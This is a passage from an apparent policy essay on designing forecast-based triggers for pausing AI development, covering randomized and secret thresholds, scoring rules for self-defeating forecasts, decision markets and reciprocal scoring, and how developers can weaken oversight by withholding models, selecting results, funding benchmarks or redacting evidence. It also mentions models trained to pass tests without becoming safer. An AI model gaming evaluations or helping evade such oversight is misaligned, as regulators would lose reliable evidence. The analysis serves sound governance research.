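Boutilier suggests that a random decision could restore complete honesty if the penalty for misreporting is steep enough near the threshold. He left the full analysis for later, and the suggestion looks too optimistic when stakes are hidden. Cowgill's theorem also covers random decisions, so organizers who ask only for a probability can't make everyone completely honest by randomizing. With squared-error penalties, the formula gives some shading whenever the stake is not zero.

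Cowgill also gives conditions under which the designer can replace any contract that keeps experts honest, including one that randomizes, with a fixed-cutoff contract that serves the designer at least as well. But his designer can ask about stakes and make large payments. Randomization is more attractive to a regulator who can do neither. It also lets organizers see whether the forecast was right when chance prevents a pause.

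Drawing a new threshold for each forecast makes a pause more likely as forecasts become more frequent. If the pooled forecast stays at 16 percent, a threshold drawn at random between 15 and 25 percent gives a 10 percent chance of a pause. With a new draw every month, the chance of a pause within a year is 72 percent. Organizers can avoid this by drawing one threshold for the whole year. Any single forecast then has the same chance of starting a pause as before, but repeating it doesn't increase that chance.

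The result of the draw should stay secret until the year is over. If forecasters learn that this year's threshold is 20, they face a sharp threshold again, which is what the draw was meant to prevent. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes systems that reveal the random choice before people respond from those that don't.

### Keeping the threshold secret

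Organizers could also deliberately set the threshold at 20 percent and keep it secret. If forecasters think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 15 to 25 percent, they shade their forecasts as they would under the random rule, but the trigger still fires exactly when it should, avoiding the wrong decisions a random threshold can cause. Boutilier notes that such secrecy reduces the reward for misreporting but doesn't remove it.

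*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of discouraging manipulation by hiding the rules to Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they couldn't predict which parts the examiners would test. The paper also cites a proposal to make the assessment of English hospitals less predictable, after hospitals had learned to manipulate published performance targets.

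Ederer and his co-authors model a worker who has two tasks and knows which one is easier for him. If the employer announces how much each task pays, he concentrates too much on the easier one. If she commits to choosing at random which task will pay more, and he dislikes risk, he protects himself by working on both. But the uncertainty makes the job less attractive, so she has to pay him more. They find that this uncertainty can be worth the extra pay, but never when the worker isn't averse enough to risk to balance his effort between the tasks.

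Secret thresholds call for caution. Not knowing whether a lie will work may put off a nervous employee, but a large company may treat the uncertainty as one more business risk and shade its forecast as far as the expected gain justifies.

Forecasters can also narrow down a secret threshold by seeing which forecasts start a pause. Suppose they first think it could be anywhere from 10 to 30. If a pooled forecast of 19 doesn't start a pause and a later one of 22 does, they know the threshold lies between 19 and 22. The range has shrunk from 20 points to 3, so the formula implies almost seven times as much shading. Anyone who learns the exact number from a friend at the regulator has an even bigger advantage.

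A secret threshold is also easy to abuse. An official who dislikes a forecast of 24 can say that the threshold was always 25. To prevent this, the regulator could give a court a sealed copy of the threshold before the forecasts arrive, to be opened after the decision.

### Drawing the panel by lot

A lottery can also choose the forecasters. Suppose 100 people submit forecasts, and the organizers draw ten of them at random and use their mean. Each person has a one in ten chance of being drawn and a tenth of the weight if she is, so her expected influence is

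1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100.

She would have the same influence if the organizers averaged all 100 forecasts. As long as the mean stays within the band, she has the same reason to shade her forecast, and the random draw only adds noise. Suppose each of the original ten estimates is the honest view of ten of the 100 people. The mean of all 100 is 22 percent, above a fixed threshold of 20. But about one time in eight, the mean of ten forecasts drawn at random would be 20 or lower, and the pause wouldn't begin.

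A draw also makes organized lying riskier for everyone. If a developer controls ten of the 100 forecasters and the organizers average all the forecasts, the developer always has a tenth of the weight. With the draw, there is a 33 percent chance that none of its forecasters are on the panel and a 6 percent chance that three or more are.

Choosing forecasters by lot is more useful when organizers can consult only a few people. Forecasters may need weeks of access to confidential tests, and a regulator can't give that to 100 people. If it can have only ten, a random draw stops an official from picking them for their opinions. Drawing them shortly before they start, and keeping their names secret until they finish, also leaves a developer less time to approach them.

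Diluting everyone's influence also weakens their incentive to tell the truth. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) designs decision rules in which each person's effect on the result shrinks toward zero as the group grows, so nobody gains much by lying. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) points out that nobody gains much by telling the truth under such rules either, and *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) notes that any report is approximately the best one a person can make. Volunteers who joined a forecast panel to influence the decision might not spend a week studying test results for a hundredth of the vote. The panel can avoid this problem by paying for accuracy.

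### Whether people would accept the result

Developers need to predict a trigger to prepare for it. If a company knows that a pause begins at 20 percent and sees the forecast reach 17, it can start work on safeguards that take months to build. If the threshold is secret, the company might start earlier, or it might decide that planning is pointless. Investors and customers would also find it harder to plan around the rule.

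The law may also be an obstacle to randomizing the trigger. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which the best random rule outperforms the best fixed one, but warns that regulations in some fields may limit the use of random rules. A company that lost billions of dollars because of a random draw would have a strong incentive to challenge its legality in court.

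A draw that prevented a pause would be even harder to defend. Suppose the pooled forecast is 24 percent, the year's threshold is drawn at 24.5, and a disaster follows. The regulator could explain that the draw had discouraged lying and produced better decisions on average, but few people would accept this from an official who had let a lottery decide. Knowing this, she would be tempted to override the draw whenever the forecast looked alarming. Forecasters would learn to expect overrides, and the band would shrink to the range she was willing to leave to chance.

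Publishing a band and drawing the threshold from within it once a year is easier to defend than keeping the whole rule secret. Everyone would know that nothing happens below 15 percent and that a pause is certain above 25. The regulator could draw the threshold in a public lottery after the forecasts arrive, so that nobody could accuse her of choosing it. If forecasts continue through the year, she would have to draw it at the start and seal it. People would probably accept a random threshold more readily for extra testing or customer screening than for a pause, because a wrong decision in either direction would do less harm and the regulator could soon reverse it.

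## Scoring forecasts when the action prevents the event

The earlier calculations of penalties for lying assumed that a pause wouldn't change whether the event happens, but a successful pause prevents it. If forecasters warn of a disaster, the regulator pauses development, and no disaster follows, the outcome doesn't show whether the forecasters were wrong or the pause worked. Unless organizers find another way to score these forecasts, forecasters won't be held accountable on the most important questions.

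### A forecast that defeats itself

Suppose a disaster has a 30 percent chance of happening without a pause and a 3 percent chance with one, and a pause begins if the forecast is above 20 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that there is only one forecaster and she knows all of this. No forecast she announces can match the resulting risk, because any forecast above 20 percent starts a pause and cuts the risk to 3 percent, while any other forecast leaves it at 30 percent.

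Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the expert's beliefs after she has made it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that a self-defeating prophecy may have no fixed point, and this example has none. The forecaster still gets a Brier score, though, and some wrong answers score better than others:

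| She reports | Does a pause begin? | Resulting risk | Error | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | No | 30% | 27 points | 0.283 |
| 20% | No | 30% | 10 points | 0.220 |
| 21% | Yes | 3% | 18 points | 0.062 |
| 30% | Yes | 3% | 27 points | 0.102 |

The forecaster does best by reporting 21 percent, although the risk is 3 percent with a pause and 30 percent without one. An event with a 3 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 30 percent chance, so by starting a pause she lowers p(1 − p), the part of the expected score that a forecaster normally can't change.

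The same incentive can cause false alarms. If the risk were 10 percent without a pause and 1 percent with one, an honest forecast of 10 percent would be correct, would rightly allow development to continue, and would get an expected score of 0.09. By reporting 21 percent, the forecaster would start an unnecessary pause and improve her expected score to 0.05. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows more generally that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

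*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes, among other repairs, scoring only the gap between the forecast and the probability that results from it. This removes the reward for making the world more predictable. But in the table, the forecast of 20 has the smallest gap and leaves the risk at 30 percent. The gap is also hard to estimate. Organizers could estimate the squared gap by multiplying the errors from two independent outcomes under the same forecast, but a single disaster provides only one outcome.

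A gradual trigger can restore a fixed point. Under the random rule, the chance of a pause rises evenly from zero at a forecast of 15 percent to 100 percent at a forecast of 25 percent. A forecast of about 19 percent then leads to a pause about 41 percent of the time, and the resulting risk is also about 19 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has only a bounded influence on the outcome, organizers can design scoring rules that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as they like. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In their simulations, prediction errors were often greater than 5 to 10 percent. Even a perfect fixed point wouldn't help the regulator much, because she couldn't learn from a forecast of 19 percent that the risk is 30 percent without a pause and 3 percent with one.

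### Voided questions

The usual solution is to ask for the risk if no pause begins. The correct answer is then 30, whether or not anyone announces it. If no pause begins, the organizers score the forecasts against what happens. If one begins, the organizers void the question, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause.

Voiding a question removes the penalty for lying only when the lie pushes the pooled forecast above the threshold. In the panel of ten, the employee who reports 4 instead of 25 prevents the pause, so the organizers score the question and her lie costs her an expected $44.10. With the threshold at 25, the campaigner who reports 63 instead of 32 would lose an expected $96.10 if the question were scored, but her lie starts the pause, which voids the question.

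This favors people who want the action, such as advocates, companies that sell the safeguard, and rivals who would gain if only their competitor had to pause. They are penalized for exaggerating only if the forecast fails to trigger the action, so they have reason to exaggerate enough to be sure it does.

The payment for a voided question can also give forecasters who had no stake in a pause a reason to want or oppose one. Each panelist earns $1,000 minus $1,000 times her Brier score. If a voided question pays the full $1,000, a panelist who puts the probability at 25 percent gains $187.50 on average when a pause begins. If it pays nothing, she loses $812.50 on average. No flat payment in between is neutral for everyone, because a panelist who puts the probability at 12 percent expects to earn $894.40 from a scored question, while one who puts it at 32 percent expects $782.40.

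Voiding also distorts track records, this time in favor of developers. Suppose a skeptic reports a 5 percent risk on every question. The true risk is 5 percent on half the questions and 30 percent on the other half, and the other forecasters report it correctly each time. The 30 percent questions trigger pauses, so the organizers void them and score the skeptic only on the rest, where she is as accurate as everyone else. If the organizers weight forecasters by their records, she keeps her full influence over the next question even though she underestimated the risk every time it was high.

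Forecasters with no interest in the decision can also have reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire one of two software developers and rewards experts for improving the forecast of whether the developer she hires will finish on time. The current forecasts are 60 percent for A and 80 percent for B. An expert believes that A's chance is 70 percent and that the forecast for B is right. If the expert says so, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, having not improved B's forecast. If the expert instead pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's forecast below 70 percent, the manager hires A and the expert expects a reward for correcting A's forecast from 60 to 70 percent.

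Compensating forecasters for their stakes doesn't solve this problem, because Boutilier assumes that everyone will see the outcome whatever the decision. That assumption is true for the mayor's ceremony, since it rains or stays dry wherever she holds it.

### Withholding the action by lot

Othman and Sandholm first formalized the problem in 2010. They showed that if a decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every forecaster in a decision market. Chen and colleagues found that organizers can restore honesty by choosing the action partly at random. The organizers must give every action some chance of being chosen, and divide the payment for each scored forecast by the probability of choosing the action that was taken.

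In the pause example, the regulator could draw a lot whenever the pooled forecast is above 20 percent, and withhold the pause 5 percent of the time. If the pause goes ahead, the forecasters earn nothing. If it is withheld, the organizers multiply their pay by 1/0.05, or 20. A forecaster who honestly reports 30 percent then earns $10,200 if the disaster happens and $18,200 if it doesn't. Including the 95 percent chance of earning nothing, her average pay is $790, the same as under ordinary scoring when the pooled forecast stays below the threshold. She therefore gains nothing by pushing the pooled forecast across the threshold in either direction, and exaggerating again costs the campaigner $96.10 on average.

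Chen and her co-authors prove that honesty can be strictly the best policy only if the decision to pause is partly random. If a high forecast always leads to a pause, people who disagree about what would happen without one earn the same amount from any given report, so no payment can give each of them a reason to report her own belief. For the same reason, a regulator who also wants honest forecasts of the risk during a pause must occasionally order a pause when the forecast is low.

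Reducing the chance of withholding the pause makes the scheme more expensive. With ten forecasters, the organizers may owe up to $200,000 if the chance is 5 percent and up to $1 million if it is 1 percent. The smallest chance they can afford is the most they might owe before weighting ($10,000 here) divided by their budget.

The lottery restores only the penalty that voiding removed. Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters care about the decision maker's action only for its effect on their scores. An employee who would lose a $5,000 bonus in a pause still has as much reason to lie as under ordinary scoring.

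*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) argues that organizers may not always need a lottery. In its model, a lender follows a fixed rule and funds the borrowers who seem most likely to repay, but forecasters' uncertainty about the lender's decision can still keep them honest. Someone on an AI panel who can't tell whether the pooled forecast will pass 20 percent is in a similar position, but members of a small panel that meets every month can usually predict whether it will.

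The regulator could also ask one expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast, an approach that Chen and colleagues analyze in a later article. She would give the expert a tiny share of the results. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a pause $50 billion, and the expert loses $10,000 in a disaster and $500 for a pause. The expert should then recommend pausing whenever it lowers the risk by more than five percentage points. No question has to be voided, because everyone sees the result of whatever the regulator does. But the $5,000 bonus is ten times what the expert would lose by recommending a pause, and the regulator would hear only one opinion. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) call it an open question how to reward several advisers who may disagree.

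### Who may withhold a safeguard

If the regulator withholds a pause 5 percent of the time, and doing so raises the risk from 3 to 30 percent, the lottery adds 1.35 percentage points of risk each time the trigger fires. For a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, that is 1,350 more expected deaths, to give ten forecasters a reason to report honestly. Doctors also withhold treatments in medical trials, but usually when they don't know whether the treatment works and the patients have agreed to take part. Here the panel has just warned of the danger, and the people exposed to it haven't agreed to take part.

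The lottery could in principle save lives overall, because dishonest forecasts also lead to deaths. If better scoring raised the share of real dangers that set off the trigger from 80 to 90 percent, the regulator would still pause in 85.5 percent of them after the lottery. But an improvement of this size seems unlikely, because the scores are so small compared with developers' stakes.

The lottery also has to be believable. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible behavior." An official's promise to risk a disaster is even harder to believe. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) write in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters don't need to know the exact decision rule, but they have to trust that every action is possible. Suppose forecasters expect the regulator to overrule nine out of ten draws that would withhold the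 pause. Someone who puts the probability at 30 percent would then expect to earn $79 if the pooled forecast passed the threshold and $790 if it didn't, so everyone on the panel would have a reason to hold the forecast down.

A regulator could make the lottery less dangerous by withholding pauses more often when the forecast is near the threshold, where she is roughly indifferent between pausing and waiting. She might withhold a pause 20 percent of the time when the forecast is 21, and 1 percent of the time when it is 60. The weights would then range from 5 to 100.

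Randomly delaying a pause adds less risk than randomly withholding it. If the 30 percent risk is spread evenly over a year, a month's delay raises the risk during that month from 0.25 percent to about 2.9 percent. A 5 percent chance of such a delay therefore adds about 0.13 percentage points of risk, a tenth as much as withholding the pause. But the organizers can score only forecasts for that month, and even when the danger is serious, the event usually won't happen within a month.

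The regulator could also randomly choose which developers must start screening their customers first. This is easiest to justify when she couldn't cover everyone at once anyway. If her staff can check only three companies a month, choosing the order by lot doesn't reduce the number covered. She could then compare minor incidents at companies with and without screening. The comparison would be less reliable if malicious users moved to companies that hadn't started yet, and it couldn't settle a question about a worldwide disaster.

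### Proxies and related questions

Wang and Pfeiffer avoid the lottery by scoring forecasts against a proxy, something observable that is related to the outcome. The decision maker has her own signal, scores the forecasters on their predictions of it, and then takes whichever action looks best. An AI regulator could commission a dangerous-capability test from an outside laboratory, seal the result, and ask the panel to predict it. The regulator would know the result whether or not a pause followed.

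If the decision maker has no signal of her own, she can offer an adviser a share of her gains for one, or reward two people for giving matching signals, with a penalty based on earlier tasks for agreeing blindly. All these versions assume that the signals are independent apart from their connection to the truth, that the decision maker scores honestly, and that the people who supply the signal don't collude with the forecasters. Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the version that uses the decision maker's own signal, and their software agents learned to do about as well as an ideal calculation using all the agents' information.

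A noisy proxy makes lying cheaper. If the regulator's test is right two-thirds of the time, as each signal was in the simulations, a forecaster who sees a 25 percent chance that the model is dangerous should expect an alarming result with a probability of about 42 percent. To pass as someone who sees a 4 percent chance of danger, she has to report about a 35 percent chance of an alarming result. Her lie shrinks from 21 points to 7, and its expected cost falls from $44.10 to $4.90.

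Interested groups can also manipulate the proxy. A developer could train its model to do well on that kind of test without making it safer. Panelists who honestly and correctly predicted a reassuring result would then give a misleading impression of the model's safety. Advocates could argue for a test that nearly every model fails.

Organizers can instead score forecasters on related questions that resolve soon, like the ones Abaluck would use to validate his evaluators. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead would save a huge number of lives in expectation. This method assumes that people who forecast ordinary events well will also forecast disasters well, and that they will be as honest when a pause depends on their answers. A pause will also make some of these questions unanswerable,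 such as whether the next model would have passed a test in March.

Here too, interested groups would try to choose the questions. A developer could propose questions about its own release dates, tell its employees the schedule and keep to it, which would give those employees nearly perfect forecasting records. A safety group that had found a serious flaw in a model could propose a question about whether anyone would report such a flaw by June.

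### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasts without observing an outcome. Organizers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other team's median. Because no outcome is needed, organizers can ask about the risk both with and without a pause, and can specify that the pause begins immediately with everything else unchanged. This avoids the error in ordinary conditional forecasts, where the decision itself can reveal what officials already knew about the danger.

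The method encourages honesty if each forecaster expects the other team to work hard and be accurate, because her best guess at their answer is then her best guess at the truth. But if everyone expects everyone else to answer zero without thinking, answering zero scores best. Karger and his co-authors acknowledge that the method is not "knave-proof," and in their simplest model they rule this outcome out by assuming that at least one forecaster always tries seriously, that the others know this, and that careful forecasters expect to reach the same answer.

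In the first experiment, 1,284 people predicted things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. One group competed for bonuses based on Brier scores, another (the reciprocal group) competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the Brier group did better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03).

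However, the superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore describes the experiment as much closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. The experiment didn't show what happens when both sides are only predicting each other.

In the second study, conducted in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted how 13 American policies or combinations of policies would affect Covid deaths. Their rankings for 2020 were similar, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement doesn't show that the rankings were right. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 if policy didn't change, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. Later research supported some of the rankings, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the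 most effective single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. The average difference was only 15 percent, but none of the policies depended on their answers.

Reciprocal scoring discourages insiders from using what only they know. Suppose an engineer has seen an alarming test and believes the risk is 60 percent, but expects the other team's median to be 15 percent. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster balances her wish to be right against the prize for matching others. If the prize matters three times as much to her as being right, she reports about 26 percent. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that somebody on the other side will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people had an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them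 would miss it is only 0.5 percent. Large teams therefore help when the information is in an obscure article, but not when it is a test result that a company keeps secret.

An interested group could also try to change what forecasters expect each other to say. A developer that publicized a forecast of 4 percent would give both teams a number to agree on, and an advocate could do the same with 60 percent. Even a forecaster who thought the number was absurd would move toward it if she expected the other team to take it seriously. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on an answer. Karger and his co-authors recommend anonymous membership and more than two teams to make this harder.

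Giving more weight to people who predict others' forecasts well might also favor one side. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants predicted each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4 percent, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that the better predictors probably understood their opponents' arguments best. But people with typical views may also find it easier to guess what others think, whether or not those views are right. In both cases, weighting forecasters by this skill would have lowered the pooled forecast, as a developer would want.

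### Review after the fact

Organizers could also ask a panel to judge later how large the risk had been. If auditors could enter the laboratories and test the models during the pause, the panel might know far more than the forecasters did. If it concluded that the risk without a pause had been 26 percent, the organizers would treat a forecast of 30 percent as 4 points off and a forecast of 4 percent as 22 points off.

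This works only if the evidence survives and the panel can put a fair probability on something that didn't happen. Forecasters would also be predicting the panel's opinion, much as in reciprocal scoring, so they would have reason to shade their forecasts toward the views of the likely panelists.

A narrower review might be more reliable. Chan models audits in which an expert pays a penalty if she fails, and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome. Without deciding whether the true risk was 20 or 30 percent, an auditor could check whether a forecaster had ignored a test result or contradicted her own notes. But a forecaster who lied carefully would keep her notes consistent with her forecast.

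Interested parties would lobby the reviewers as hard as they had lobbied the forecasters. The developer would point to a quiet year as proof that the danger had been small, while the regulator who ordered the pause and the advocates who demanded it would want the reviewers to find that it had been large. Organizers could choose the reviewers by lot before anyone submitted a forecast, and give them the original evidence without telling them whether the trigger had fired. Withholding that information might work if the trigger only required extra screening at one company, but the reviewers would already know about a pause that had stopped an entire industry.

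## Developers' control over the information

A developer that can't influence the forecasters directly can still affect their forecast by controlling what information they receive. In the earlier example, a developer hid one worrying test, and an honest panel's forecast dropped far enough to prevent the pause. A stricter conflict-of-interest rule wouldn't have helped, because the forecast would have dropped even if nobody on the panel had a stake in the result.

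Outsiders may have been in this position in 2026 without anyone intending it. When METR studied Anthropic that autumn, the company had trained several models it had not released. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. With the internal models included, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows this question closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had disclosed the trend, however, publishing an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's.

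### Holding back a model or a result

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had given AI less than a 20 percent chance of doing this by the end of the year, on slightly stricter criteria. Traders could study only the public models.

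Withholding a model, like hiding a test, can stop either kind of trigger from working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI research, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

A developer can also publish its successes without its failures. In August 2026, OpenAI posted *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it called a selection of results from an unreleased model. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI gave the cost of each solution, under $2,000, but not the number of problems on which it had spent as much and failed. A forecaster in August therefore couldn't tell whether the model's success rate was closer to ten in ten or ten in 4,000. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but didn't list them.

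OpenAI supplied much of the missing information on 6 October, when it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. Outsiders still can't calculate a success rate, because they don't know how many correct but minor results OpenAI left out. The company didn't name the model or publish its prompts, and it summarized the model's reasoning for only ten of the groups, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

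None of this shows that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. Checking proofs takes time, and some were still wrong in October. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after the release and revised 14 others. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged companies to publish promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power. A regulator who ran a trigger could ask for less information, and sooner. A monthly count of problems attempted, solved and checked would give forecasters most of what they need, and the proofs could follow later.

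### Choosing what to test, and how hard

If each of five independent tests would detect a dangerous capability 70 percent of the time, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one misses it. A developer who can choose which test to publish would then usually have one that missed the capability. The number of attempts also affects the result. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task on 5 percent of its attempts will probably fail if the tester tries once, but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

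Under an evidence trigger, such a result counts in full, even if the test was weak. Forecasters can discount a test that looks weak, but only if they know how many attempts the tester made and which other tests the company ran.

A developer also has less reason to look hard for results that would oblige it to take expensive measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as one of Anthropic's own arguments for changing its safety policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold could require costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

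### Paying for the benchmark

Epoch AI, a research group, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard mathematics problems with unpublished answers. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch said its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It said OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, and Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50. The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that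 OpenAI might have reported a higher score because it used more computing power, a better setup or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score close to Epoch's.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the answers. But forecasters who treated the first score as the result of an independent test gave it too much weight, through no fault of their own. For an evidence trigger, the direction of the error depends on the test. If a developer has the answers to a test of dangerous capabilities, its model may score too high and fire the trigger early. If it has the questions from a safety test, which it wants to pass, the trigger may fire late.

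Withholding some answers from a developer is of limited help. Suppose a model solves 60 of the 250 problems whose answers its developer has (24 percent) and 7 of the other 50 (14 percent). The gap looks suspicious, but one of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight.

### Timing and redaction

Evidence that arrives the day after a forecast doesn't count until the next round. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published on 5 November. A panel that met on 1 November would have missed the results, and if it met quarterly, its next forecast would have come in February. A publication delay sets an evidence trigger back only by the length of the delay, because the trigger fires whenever the result appears. Advocates can take advantage of the schedule too, by publishing an alarming study just before the panel meets.

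Even regular reports can be out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the last one may therefore describe models from seven months earlier. If capabilities double every four months, they will have more than tripled in that time. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the company itself decides whether a model does.

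When a developer redacts evidence, forecasters can't check the conclusions drawn from it. For its autumn study, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that information. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. These are good terms for such an agreement, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside forecasters who read METR's summary can't choose between those interpretations, so they will mostly repeat METR's judgement, and averaging their forecasts won't cancel any errors in it.

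Small redactions matter most near a threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold at double the normal pace of AI progress. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. If the uncertainty around 1.97 were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of being above two would be 46 percent. A forecaster who had only the public statement might reasonably have put that chance at 10 percent.

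METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### Defining the measure

Whoever defines a measure can decide what an evidence trigger responds to and what forecasters are asked to predict. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate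 Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (fully autonomous).

By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work (level 4) and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent (level 3 or higher). The RAND paper's suggested trigger was AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Anthropic was only about halfway there if "substantially automating" means leading the work, but had easily passed the trigger if it means collaborating on large pieces of work. Forecasters would need to know which meaning applied to predict when the trigger would be met.

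Errors by the rating model could also distort the headline figure. About 64 percent of the work was rated level 3. If the model had rated a tenth of that work one level too low, the correct headline figure would be about 32 percent instead of 26. It could equally have rated some tasks too high. A constant bias would distort the headline figure more than its growth since February, when it was below 1 percent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

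Outsiders could check this with fairly little work. If they rated 400 of the 15,000 tasks, drawn at random, they could estimate, to within about four percentage points, the share that Claude leads. They would also have to confirm that the 15,000 tasks were a fair sample of Anthropic's research.

Other measures of the same trend give very different numbers. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR put the overall rate of capability progress at about twice the earlier rate. Responding to an earlier staff figure of four times, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tentatively estimates that AI was effectively speeding up their labor by a factor of 1.55. These figures are compatible,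 because people can write code much faster and still have to wait for experiments to finish. But a trigger set at "three times" would fire on staff-reported productivity and not on the other two measures.

The baseline also matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's policy requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. Suppose an index normally rose 10 points a year but once rose 15 a year for several model generations. The threshold is then 30 points a year rather than 20, so progress at 25 would not cross it.

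### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists' answer to selective disclosure is to assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding information about a product from buyers who do this.

Suppose each developer has a test score between 0 (harmless) and 100 (very dangerous), every score is equally likely, and each developer wants the panel to think its score is low. If nobody publishes, the panel assumes each score is 50, so every developer with a score below 50 does better to publish. The panel then assumes that a silent developer has a score of about 75, the average of those left. So developers between 50 and 75 publish too, and the panel raises its guess to 87.5. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

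The argument needs several conditions:

- the panel knows that the developer has a result;
- the developer can't publish a false one;
- publishing costs nothing;
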